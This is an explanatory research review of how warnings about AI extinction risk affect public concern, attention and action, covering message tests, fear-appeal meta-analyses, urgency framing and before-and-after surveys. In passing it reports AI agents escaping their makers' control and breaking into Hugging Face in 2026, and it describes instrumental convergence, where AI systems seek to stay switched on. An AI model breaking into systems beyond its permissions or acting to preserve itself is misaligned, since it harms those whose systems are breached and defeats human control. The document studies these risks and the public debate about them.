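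The exception is the 0.42-point fall in Study 2 in how much participants thought immediate harms would matter if they happened. It narrowly missed the usual significance threshold after adjustment, and Study 3 measured the effect again with a larger sample. The 95% interval for Study 3, calculated from the unadjusted p-value of 0.45, runs from about −0.2 to +0.4. This allows for a slight distraction effect, but not one as large as Study 2 suggested. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British and none in Study 3 were, so a distraction effect confined to Britain remains possible, though nobody has offered a reason to expect one.

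In every group, including the control group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. Yet they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if existential harm includes the death of everyone. Perhaps they gave high ratings to anything that sounded serious, or didn't take the catastrophe literally.

Hoes and Gilardi collected some rankings in the first two studies, but their main test relies on ratings, which let a person give bias and extinction 9 out of 10 each. A minister with one bill to introduce, or a charity with one grant to give, has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accordingly treats the experiments as evidence that extinction warnings don't distract individuals from immediate harms, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators. *Examining Popular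 Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the distraction argument largely unsupported, since attention to immediate harms has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. That is reassuring, but attention to immediate harms might have grown faster without the extinction warnings.

### Jobs, children or extinction?

Even if extinction warnings do no harm to other causes, another subject might bring more people into politics. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should lead with jobs and children. They give three psychological reasons against leading with extinction: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. All three come from research on other topics, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested them directly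 on AI messages.

Their message test ran on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each of 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

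Researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. In its simplest form, a message's score is

(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown.

A message scores 1 if everyone always prefers it, −1 if everyone always rejects it, and 0 if people pick it as best and worst equally often. This method makes people choose between messages, whereas on an ordinary scale many people would call all 18 "very compelling". Each respondent saw each message about three times, for roughly 3,500 showings per message, so the order of the themes is unlikely to be due to sampling chance.

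Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by the three about children, which performed most consistently. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, although it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme averaged zero.

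### Why a message can come last and still persuade

Every MaxDiff question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores average out to around zero, and some messages will score below zero even if all 18 are excellent. Respondents could not say whether a message was better or worse than hearing nothing, and Trippenbach and colleagues had no group that saw no message.

Suppose a campaign could measure how many people in two towns would sign a petition after reading each of four messages. The figures are invented.

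| Message | Would sign in Town A | Would sign in Town B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30% |
| Jobs | 32% | 32% |
| Children | 31% | 31% |
| Weapons | 29% | 29% |
| Extinction | 28% | 28% |

A MaxDiff test could give the same ranking in both towns, with extinction last, even though the extinction message raises signing by 8 points in Town A and lowers it by 2 in Town B, where the campaign would do better to say nothing. The ranking also doesn't show how close the messages are. Only 4 points separate jobs from extinction, but if most people share that slight preference, they will repeatedly pick extinction as the weakest message.

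The test is therefore useful to a campaign with room for one message and no strong preference about which to send. It can't support the paper's broader conclusion that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public". Hoes and Gilardi did include a group that saw no headlines, and extinction headlines raised concern relative to that group. But their main results are about concern, and a message could easily raise concern without getting anyone to act.

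Presentation can matter as much as theme. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study in which stories with an identifiable victim raised more concern than stories without one, apparently because they were more vivid. The most compelling story was about the victim of an unusual harm, a nerve agent that an AI had designed. Campaigners warning about extinction can't describe a survivor, but they can describe a smaller disaster of the same kind.

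### Who ran the test, and when

Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that wants to make responsible AI a public priority. The others work for the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They are communicators recommending a strategy, and they argue against extinction messages before they report the test. This may have influenced which messages they wrote and how they read the results, though it is no reason to doubt the numbers.

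Their strategy also draws on a larger survey, Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), for which researchers questioned about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. About 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs, and 69% of parents worried about their children forming a romantic relationship with an AI. AI itself ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people see AI as one part of a system that is already making their lives less secure, and that campaigners should start from those grievances. A year later, Futurion (2026) found even more widespread pessimism about AI and unemployment in Sweden.

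The survey also sorted people into 20 groups by attitude and identified five as especially ready to act. One of these, the "World Guardians", consists of older, better-off progressives who vote, sign petitions and worry about future generations, but don't expect to lose their own jobs to AI. A campaign that focused only on jobs might miss some of the people most likely to help it.

Worry about jobs doesn't automatically become political. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about their jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) introduce a large experiment on AI and the economy by noting that AI has not become a strongly polarising issue even though people widely expect it to transform work.

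A British trial provides some independent support for ranking extinction last. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology founder, the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms in March 2026. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The group's funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, planned to measure real actions as well as intentions, and over a quarter of participants signed a real petition. This is a stronger design than asking people which message they prefer. But the index only scores harms relative to each other, so extinction's 14 doesn't show how many people the text made more willing to act. Which harm ranks first also depends on which harms are tested, and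 the American test had no messages about the environment.

The American test also predates the events most likely to have changed its result. In October 2025 people knew of AI systems escaping their makers' control only from films, but by August 2026 it had actually happened. If Trippenbach and colleagues are right that extinction warnings fail because nobody has experienced anything similar, the break-ins that summer should have made the warnings easier to believe.

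Focus groups suggest that describing a real incident can make warnings about future AI dangers more believable. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on scripts that the message-testing firm Engagious played to conservative and liberal Americans in late July and again in August. The July script relied on warnings from the heads of AI companies, and conservatives in particular found the catastrophic risks far-fetched. For August, the firm replaced those warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, many were horrified, and the future dangers no longer came across as fearmongering.

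However, focus groups are small, and Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, including an acknowledgement that the subject sounds like science fiction. The result is a good reason to repeat the 2025 test with new messages, but it is not evidence of how that test would turn out.

### Would the support carry over?

Campaigners who care most about extinction can also reply that even if warnings about jobs and children attract more people, those people may not support the policies that would prevent extinction. A parent worried about chatbots may want age checks, and a truck driver may want a ban on driverless trucks. A government could grant both requests without placing any limit on superintelligence, and the parent and the driver might then be satisfied.

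Trippenbach and colleagues take this objection seriously. They hope that anger about a specific harm, such as a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, will lead to general rules on safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which regulators could later apply to catastrophic risks. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a single environmental agenda. But they call the comparison a heuristic rather than a prediction, and accept that a campaign could win age restrictions and go no further. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, which recommends much the same strategy, concedes that the overlap between rules for specific harms and rules for catastrophic risks is its least proven claim.

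The evidence is better for moderate policies. In its July groups, Engagious found that people supported six measures, including government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that, of 1,007 likely voters, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems and 82% wanted companies to hold off on smarter-than-human AI until they can show they control it. The institute campaigns for AI safety, and its statements were easy to agree with, so real support is probably lower, but policies can still be popular when their subject makes a weak slogan.

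A researcher could test whether support carries over by showing randomly chosen groups a message about jobs, a message about extinction or no message, and then asking each group to sign a real petition for an international limit on superintelligence. If the jobs message was the most persuasive here too, the campaigners' objection would be much weaker.

### How long the effects last

Nearly all of these measurements come from the minutes after people saw a message. The Existential Risk Observatory did not follow up with its participants, but noted that in earlier research about half of an effect like this persisted. At that rate, the rise in its participants' average extinction estimate would shrink from 6.8 points to about 3.4. Whether it would keep shrinking after that matters more for a campaign that hopes to influence an election or a treaty years later.

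Longer studies are feasible. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv, who assigned more than 1,500 workers to a human manager or an "AI boss" and surveyed them weeks later. Working for an algorithm barely changed their views on the use of AI in government, while factual information shifted opinion significantly. The experiment didn't test warnings about extinction, but a similar delay in studies that do would show which warnings people still remember and believe weeks later.

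Outside the laboratory, some factors would weaken the effect of warnings and others would strengthen it. People scroll past most of what campaigners post, whereas participants in an experiment are paid to read it, and the public also sees opposing messages from the industry. But a campaign can repeat its warnings, and an event like the Hugging Face break-in can remind people of a warning they had half forgotten.

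## Does a fearful or urgent tone help people respond, or put them off?

Groups that agree about the dangers of AI can describe them in very different tones. One might calmly explain the risk and a law that would reduce it, while another says everyone could die and time has nearly run out. In experiments, frightening messages usually persuade people slightly more than milder ones, and researchers have found little evidence that they backfire on average. But most of those experiments concern dangers that people can reduce themselves, such as lung cancer, and the results depend heavily on whether the message offers a remedy that people believe in.

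### Urgent facts and urgent language

"Urgent" can describe a situation or the way people talk about it. For example, the sentence "A company may build superintelligence within five years, and treaties often take longer than that to negotiate" describes a situation. It may be wrong, but a reader can ask for evidence for both parts. A countdown clock, the words "last chance" and a petition that closes at midnight are techniques that make people feel time is short whether or not it is.

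A message can sound more or less urgent than its subject is, since a dull government report can contain an urgent fact and a shop can advertise a routine sale with a countdown. Research on persuasion can show whether a technique gets people to act, but not whether the claim is true. Evidence that alarming language repels readers would not mean that superintelligence is further away. A campaigner could be right that very little time remains but wrong that sounding alarmed is the best way to tell people.

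### Witte's model of fear

According to early theories of fear appeals, a moderate amount of fear persuades best, because too much makes people stop listening. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed a different explanation, the extended parallel process model, in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*. In her model, people's response to a frightening message depends on what they believe about the remedy.

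Suppose a man reads an article saying that AI could kill everyone within ten years and that he should write to his member of parliament. He first judges how bad the outcome would be (its severity) and how likely it is to happen to him (his susceptibility). If the danger seems trivial or far-fetched, he stops there and forgets the article.

If an article convinces readers that the danger is both serious and likely, they become frightened, and the fear motivates them to assess the action it recommends, such as writing a letter. They consider whether the action would prevent the disaster (what psychologists call response efficacy) and whether they are capable of doing it (self-efficacy). If they are confident of both, they try to control the danger and write the letter. If they doubt either, they try to control their fear instead. They may deny the danger, avoid the subject, or decide that the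 writer is manipulating them and reject the advice out of irritation.

When a message doesn't mention a remedy, people rely on their own experience to judge whether acting would help. Someone who has written to politicians before and never had a reply will probably think it wouldn't.

Under this model, a warning can fail in two ways that look the same in an opinion poll. Some people say they aren't worried because they never believed the threat, and others say so because they found it too frightening to think about. The first group needs better evidence of the danger, but more evidence could make the second group even more defensive, so they need a more convincing remedy.

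### What the experiments found

Witte and Mike Allen tested the model in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), which statistically combined the results of earlier studies. *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur* (Allen and Witte, 2004), a shortened French version, reports that stronger fear appeals had small positive correlations with attitudes (0.14), intentions (0.11) and behaviour (0.15) in line with the message. A correlation of 0.15 means that the strength of the fear appeal accounted for only about 2% of the variation in behaviour.

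Stronger fear appeals also produced more defensive reactions, such as denial and avoidance (a correlation of 0.20). People who reacted defensively tended to change less. A frightening message can therefore persuade some people, put others off, and still have a positive effect on average.

There was less support for Witte's most distinctive prediction, that fear would not make a message with a weak remedy more persuasive because people who doubt the remedy respond to fear with denial. Frightening messages with a weak remedy persuaded people more than mild messages with a weak remedy. Threat and efficacy each seemed to help separately, with no statistically significant interaction between them, although Allen and Witte note that they may have had too few studies to detect one.

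*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with 27,372 participants. It compared people who saw a more frightening message with people who saw a less frightening one or none. The average difference between the groups was 0.29 standard deviations (*d* = 0.29), so the typical person who saw the more frightening message was further in the message's direction than about 61% of the comparison group.

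Fearful messages had an effect of 0.43 when they included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 when they didn't. Those without one still worked, but only about half as well. However, the studies also differed in other ways, and the messages with efficacy statements may have been better written.

Adding more fear did not seem to help. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison between high and moderate fear, the difference was −0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.24. Campaigners who already warn that AI could cause a catastrophe would probably gain little by describing the deaths in graphic detail.

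Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which fear appeals backfired on average. But results varied far more between studies than chance would explain, and some were clearly negative, so a particular campaign could still backfire.

A stricter analysis gives more support to Witte. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did rather than what they said. This is the better design for testing the model, but only six studies qualified. In these, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and efficacy changed behaviour only when threat was high (*d* = 0.71). The two analyses differ on whether fear without a remedy has a small effect or none, but both imply that a campaign should include a remedy.

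Research on fear appeals doesn't settle whether a campaign should emphasize that a remedy works or that people can carry it out. *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, a review by critics of fear appeals, concludes that persuading people they can act is especially important. But in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) found that telling people they could carry out the remedy made no detectable difference. Across 158 comparisons, the effect of fear appeals was 0.35 when the message said the remedy works and 0.18 when it didn't mention whether the remedy works.

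Only one of the 84 manuscripts in that analysis varied the "you can do it" information on its own, so the evidence against it is weak. Still, if Bigsby and Albarracín are right, AI campaigns have put much of their effort into the easier half of the problem, making it simple to act. A web form that drafts a letter to a politician makes writing easier but doesn't convince anyone that the letter will help.

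### Why AI may be different from smoking

About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín examined were about health. A smoker can greatly reduce her own risk of lung cancer by quitting, whatever other smokers do, but whether writing to a politician reduces the risk from superintelligence depends on many other people.

Using invented figures, she might think there is a 95% chance that she can send the letter, a 20% chance that enough others will write, a 30% chance that her government would then act, and a 30% chance that rival countries would follow. Multiplying these gives the whole plan less than a 2% chance of working, and her letter is only a small part of it. Under Witte's model, a badly frightened person with these beliefs has good reason to avoid thinking about the risk.

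People also take part in politics for reasons other than expecting to change the result. They vote in elections that one ballot almost never decides, and they may march out of duty, loyalty or anger. Allen and Witte note that fear appeals also provoke anger, sadness and surprise, and that nobody knows exactly how these emotions affect persuasion. Anger at AI companies might bring people to a protest even if they doubt it will succeed.

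Studies of environmental messages are a closer comparison, because no individual can stop climate change or clean up a river alone. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.24 for environmental and social topics, close to the average for all topics, but Bigsby and Albarracín found only 0.06 for environmental ones. The second study counted intentions and behaviour but not attitudes, so frightening people about the environment may change their attitudes more than their intentions or behaviour. However, each estimate comes from 13 or fewer comparisons, and the 95% interval for the 0.24 estimate runs from 0.02 to 0.45, which includes 0.06.

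Even in health research, few studies measure whether people act on a message. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, and only one measured whether people got vaccinated. That study found the same uptake of tetanus vaccine with and without a fear appeal.

AI campaigns also have a harder time convincing people of the threat. Few people doubt that smoking kills, so an anti-smoking message can move quickly to the remedy. Many people think extinction from AI is very unlikely. Witte's model predicts that they will ignore the warning before considering what to do about it, so even a moving account of a possible treaty would not sway them.

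### A direct test with AI

For her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger tested fearful and hopeful messages about AI. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three said that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if someone misused them or they escaped control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one began with fear and ended with hope.

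| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived risk | Highest after the fearful article, then the mixed one, then the hopeful one |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Higher than in the control group after all three; no significant difference between them |
| Support for a six-month pause on some AI development | Highest after the fearful article |
| Intention to read or talk more about AI risk | Slightly higher than in the control group after the fearful and hopeful articles |

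The fearful article changed extreme ratings the most. Among its readers, 9% rated existential risk as "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who rated it "extremely low" was about two-thirds lower. But readers found the fearful article less credible, which seems to have limited its effect. They may have doubted it because they noticed that it mentioned only dangers, rather than because of its fearful tone.

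Readers of the hopeful article supported regulation most on average, although their lead over the other groups could be due to chance. People who felt more afraid were more supportive of regulation, so the hopeful article's result can't be explained by fear lowering support. Roniger attributes the article's success partly to its credibility and partly to readers' greater belief that regulation would work. This fits Bigsby and Albarracín's finding that people respond more when they believe in the remedy.

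People who felt more hopeful tended to be less supportive of a pause. This makes sense, because someone who reads that researchers are making progress on safety has less reason to think they need to stop. A hopeful tone is therefore less risky in a campaign for an agency to regulate AI than in a campaign for a pause. Support also differed by political group. In a reply to readers, Roniger mentions that Republicans saw higher risk but were less supportive of regulation.

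Roniger acknowledges that she had one summer to complete the study, tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses, and had trouble choosing the right statistical analysis. In the comments on her post, Otto, of the Existential Risk Observatory, pointed out that she used a single article for each tone, so the articles could have differed in some other way that affected the answers.

Her sample may also have been too small to detect some differences. If each group had about 300 people, the margin of error for comparing two groups is about 0.16 standard deviations. That is more than half the average effect of fear appeals that Tannenbaum and colleagues found, so "no significant difference" on regulation doesn't mean the three articles worked equally well.

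The explanations involving emotion and credibility are less certain than the comparisons between articles, because the study assigned articles at random but did not control how frightened people felt afterwards. People who already favoured a pause may have been more easily frightened.

### Emergencies and deadlines

Climate campaigners have used alarming images and deadlines for longer than AI campaigners have. In *Fear Won't Do It*, O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole (2009) studied how people in Britain responded to pictures of climate change. Dramatic pictures got people's attention and made the problem seem important, but also left them feeling helpless. Pictures of practical steps, such as saving energy at home, made people feel more able to act but made climate change seem less important. The study was small and measured feelings rather than action, but its results suggest that a campaign may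 need both kinds of picture.

Emergency language seems to matter less than the content of the message. Feldman and Hart (2021), in *Upping the ante?*, showed Americans news about "climate change", a "climate crisis" or a "climate emergency". The choice of term had little effect on their emotions or willingness to act, though "climate emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible. The topic of the news had larger effects. Compared with news about action on climate change, news about its impacts made people more afraid, less hopeful and less confident that anything would help.

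In *The Mere Urgency Effect*, Zhu, Yang and Hsee (2018) found that people were more likely to choose a less rewarding task over a better one if the worse one seemed about to expire, even when the time limit made no practical difference. A campaign that sets a closing date might therefore collect more signatures, but some signers would be responding to the date rather than the argument, and they may lose interest once it passes.

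Giving a date for the danger itself makes the threat seem closer, but it can also make the remedy seem less likely to work. If people hear that superintelligence will arrive in two years and know that their legislature takes three years to pass a major law, they may conclude that it is already too late.

In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, Asayama and colleagues (2019) warned against fixed dates, partly because the public may stop trusting people whose deadlines pass without an obvious disaster. That can happen even when a warning was justified, as with the year 2000 computer bug.

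The problem is worse when the date comes from a forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2030. If a campaign shortens this to "superintelligence by 2030", it has a 50% chance of looking foolish on 1 January 2031, even if the forecast was reasonable. Keeping the probability would make the claim much easier to defend if superintelligence hadn't arrived by then. It also gives people a sound reason to hurry, since a 50% chance of catastrophe within a few years would justify acting well before anyone was sure.

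### Can people run out of worry?

Some psychologists have suggested that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that becoming more worried about one danger leaves them less worried about others. If so, a successful campaign about AI might reduce concern about climate change or pandemics, and the next economic crisis might displace concern about AI.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a severe test of this theory. In *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after the pandemic had begun. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen.

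Sisco and colleagues (2023) separated worry from attention in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses*. They found that attention to COVID-19 reduced attention to climate change, but people who became more worried about one did not become less worried about the other. This is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which extinction headlines did not generally make people less concerned about AI's immediate harms.

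A campaigner can probably frighten people about AI without making them complacent about the climate. But attention is limited because a front page has room for only a few stories, so the campaign may still push a climate story out of that day's news.

### Do reminders of death make people turn away?

Trippenbach and colleagues, who recommend campaigning on jobs and children, argue that extinction warnings as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" get attention but then trigger psychological defences that lead most people to dismiss them. Their argument is based on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious, and that people protect themselves by avoiding the subject, bolstering their self-esteem and clinging to their existing worldview.

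Part of the evidence for this theory is in doubt. The joint project *Many Labs 4* (2022) repeated a well-known experiment in which Americans who thought about their own death became more hostile to criticism of their country. It could not reproduce the effect, although supporters of the theory dispute its methods.

Fear appeals test the theory more directly, since many mention death. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared messages that used the word "death" with messages that did not, and concluded that the theory's predictions failed. The figures below are *d* values, with 95% intervals in brackets.

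| When researchers measured the effect | Message mentioned death | Message did not mention death |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 0.16 (0.04 to 0.27) | 0.34 (0.25 to 0.44) |
| 1–14 days later | 0.79 (0.21 to 1.37) | 0.02 (−0.29 to 0.33) |
| More than 14 days later | 0.35 (0.19 to 0.51) | 0.46 (0.03 to 0.88) |

These results fit terror management theory better than that conclusion suggests. Tannenbaum and colleagues treated two effects as equal whenever their confidence intervals overlapped, but the difference between two effects can be statistically significant even when their intervals overlap. When responses were measured on the same day, messages that mentioned death were less effective by 0.18, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.33. The disadvantage did not clearly persist in later measurements. The theory predicts a similar pattern, in which people push thoughts of death away at first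 and respond more constructively later.

The two sets of messages also covered different topics, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the word "death", and the 0.79 comes from only five samples. But even on the same day, messages that mentioned death persuaded people more than milder messages or no message. At most, the word weakened a positive effect for a while, which is much less than the general rejection that Trippenbach and colleagues expect.

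Their own examples also count against them. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, reminds its viewers of death throughout, yet they name it as a success in raising the importance of an issue. They explain the exception by pointing out that people knew what had happened to Hiroshima and remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That may be right, but it implies that it is hard to make people care about extinction from AI because it is unfamiliar, rather than because it reminds them of death.

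Roniger's fearful article did not lead readers to avoid the subject either. They were slightly more likely than people who read nothing to say they would look for information about AI risk and discuss it with someone in the next six months. She did not check whether they did.

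## Do people come away better informed, or only more worried?

A person who becomes more worried after a warning about AI may have learned something, or may only have picked up the speaker's mood. Asking people how concerned they are can't separate the two, because someone who followed the whole argument and someone who remembers only that everyone might die can both answer "very concerned". Two studies from 2026 looked more closely at how people's views change. In both, people became more pessimistic about AI, and in one they also became more confident. Neither study measured whether they understood the subject better.

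### Ways to measure understanding

The simplest way to tell whether a campaign informs people is to quiz them before and after they see its message. Researchers already use such quizzes to measure what people learn from organised public discussion. A quiz on AI risk might ask whether engineers write a model's behaviour line by line, or whether most AI researchers think extinction is more likely than not. Some of the correct answers should be awkward for the campaign, because otherwise a high score shows only that people remember what the campaign told them. Remembering a message doesn't make people better informed if the message is wrong. Matt Shumer's essay, for instance, contained errors that an attentive reader would have absorbed.

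Explaining an argument is a harder test than answering a quiz. A researcher can ask people to set out the argument that developers might lose control of AI and the best objection to it, then have someone from each side judge whether the summary is fair. People who write that AI will "turn evil" have missed the argument, which is about capable systems pursuing the wrong aims. If they can give the argument but no objection, they know only one side of the dispute. These answers take much longer to mark than a quiz, and the markers must not know who heard the talk.

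People can learn something and still end up surer than they should be. Psychologists call a person well calibrated if her confidence matches how often she is right. Suppose, with invented figures, that a woman answers 20 true-or-false questions about AI before and after a talk. Before it, she gets 10 right and is, on average, 55% sure of each answer. Afterwards she gets 12 right and is 85% sure. She has learned something, but she is also surer of her wrong answers, and her overconfidence (her average confidence minus the share she got right) has risen from 5 points to 25.

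Nobody can check calibration this way for extinction, because it can happen at most once. Researchers and journalists therefore often compare the public's estimates with experts' and treat the gap as a measure of how misinformed the public is.

### Why agreement with experts is a poor standard

The best-known expert figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because some researchers gave very high figures. Someone who leaves a talk believing the probability is 15% is therefore close to the mean expert estimate but three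 times above the median.

The answers also depended on the wording of the question, with between 38% and 51% of the researchers giving at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cautions that its respondents have no unusual skill at forecasting. It cites an extreme example of framing effects from Ezra Karger and colleagues, who found that the public's median estimate of existential risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when they changed the examples and format of the question. Estimates that unstable are a weak basis for judging whether anyone is too worried or not worried enough. The research group AI Impacts repeated the expert survey in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon".

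The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel that includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports newer figures from a survey in May and June 2026. Panel members estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's estimates depended heavily on how fast AI improves.

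| Catastrophe by the end of | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert's figures for 2100 differ by a factor of five between the two scenarios, so the public has no single figure to agree with. Neither figure updates the 5% from 2023, because the questions cover different outcomes. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would leave billions alive, while the older question included a permanent loss of power that might kill nobody.

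The panel's other questions allow a direct comparison with the public. Some of the answers below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers a survey from April and May.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |
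| Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Share expecting AI to make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |

The public is more pessimistic than experts about AI in general, but thinks a major AI disaster is much less likely than experts do. A frightening film could easily move its viewers closer to the experts on the likelihood of disaster and further from them on AI in general. Whether the film appeared to inform its viewers would then depend on which question the pollster asked.

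Expert views are also changing quickly. The same survey asked panellists to rate AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-level scale, repeating a question from the summer of 2025. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. The gap therefore grew from 0.68 to 0.81 without the public becoming less informed. Some expert forecasts become outdated within weeks. METR, an independent evaluation group, measures the length of the longest software tasks that AI models can reliably complete, in hours of skilled human work. The median expert expected the record at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

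Both panel surveys predate the summer's break-ins. In September, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control catastrophically and irreversibly in the very near term. Two months later, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Someone who adopted the experts' view in 2023 and still holds it would now disagree with many of them.

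An average also doesn't show how much experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of those forecasts also fell far short of what the heads of AI companies predict, so a forecast depends heavily on which expert is asked.

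Experts can still disagree about AI risk after studying each other's arguments. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, forecasters who were worried about AI and forecasters who were sceptical examined each other's reasoning. They were roughly 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe, and neither group moved substantially towards the other. The institute expected that settling one of the most important short-term questions between them would narrow the gap by only about 1 percentage point. A well-informed member of the public could therefore reasonably side with either group.

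Some experts don't know the argument they are rejecting. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The experts who were least concerned were also the least familiar with such concepts. Their unfamiliarity may explain their lack of concern, or they may not have read about a danger they already found implausible. Either way, someone who can explain instrumental convergence after a public talk understands part of the case better than many specialists do, however likely she thinks an AI catastrophe is.

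Even the question of whether AI researchers worry about extinction has no simple answer. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation asked more than 4,000 of them what worried them most about AI, and existential threat was not the main answer (*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). This is compatible with the other surveys, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about misinformation, which she can already see.

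### Before and after a Harvard talk

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then put common objections to him in a 35-minute conversation, and the audience asked questions afterward. Kestin asked, for example, whether large language models might be easier to align because training on human writing may make them better at interpreting human goals. Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

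Of about 180 people in the room, 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead "largely unimpeded by external intervention". The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

Most of this difference comes from the answer options. People chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares treated each answer as the midpoint of its range.

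| Range | Counted as |
|---|---|
| Under 5% | 2.5% |
| 5–20% | 12.5% |
| 20–40% | 30% |
| 40–60% | 50% |
| 60–80% | 70% |
| 80–95% | 87.5% |
| Above 95% | 97.5% |

The median of the 89 answers is the 45th when they are ranked from lowest to highest. It can only take one of the seven values in the table, so it doesn't change until enough people move to a different range, and then it jumps. Before the talk, at most 44 people had chosen a range above 60%, and afterwards at least 45 had. If the first number was exactly 44, one person moving up one range would have been enough to raise the median from 50% to 70%, while raising the mean by only 0.2 points.

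The mean is the better summary, though the ranges make it approximate too. A change from 59% to 61% counts as a 20-point move, while a change from 41% to 59% counts as no change. On this measure, 29 people moved up, 6 moved down and 54 (61%) gave the same answer twice. It would be accurate to report that a third of the audience became more worried and most of the rest did not change their minds.

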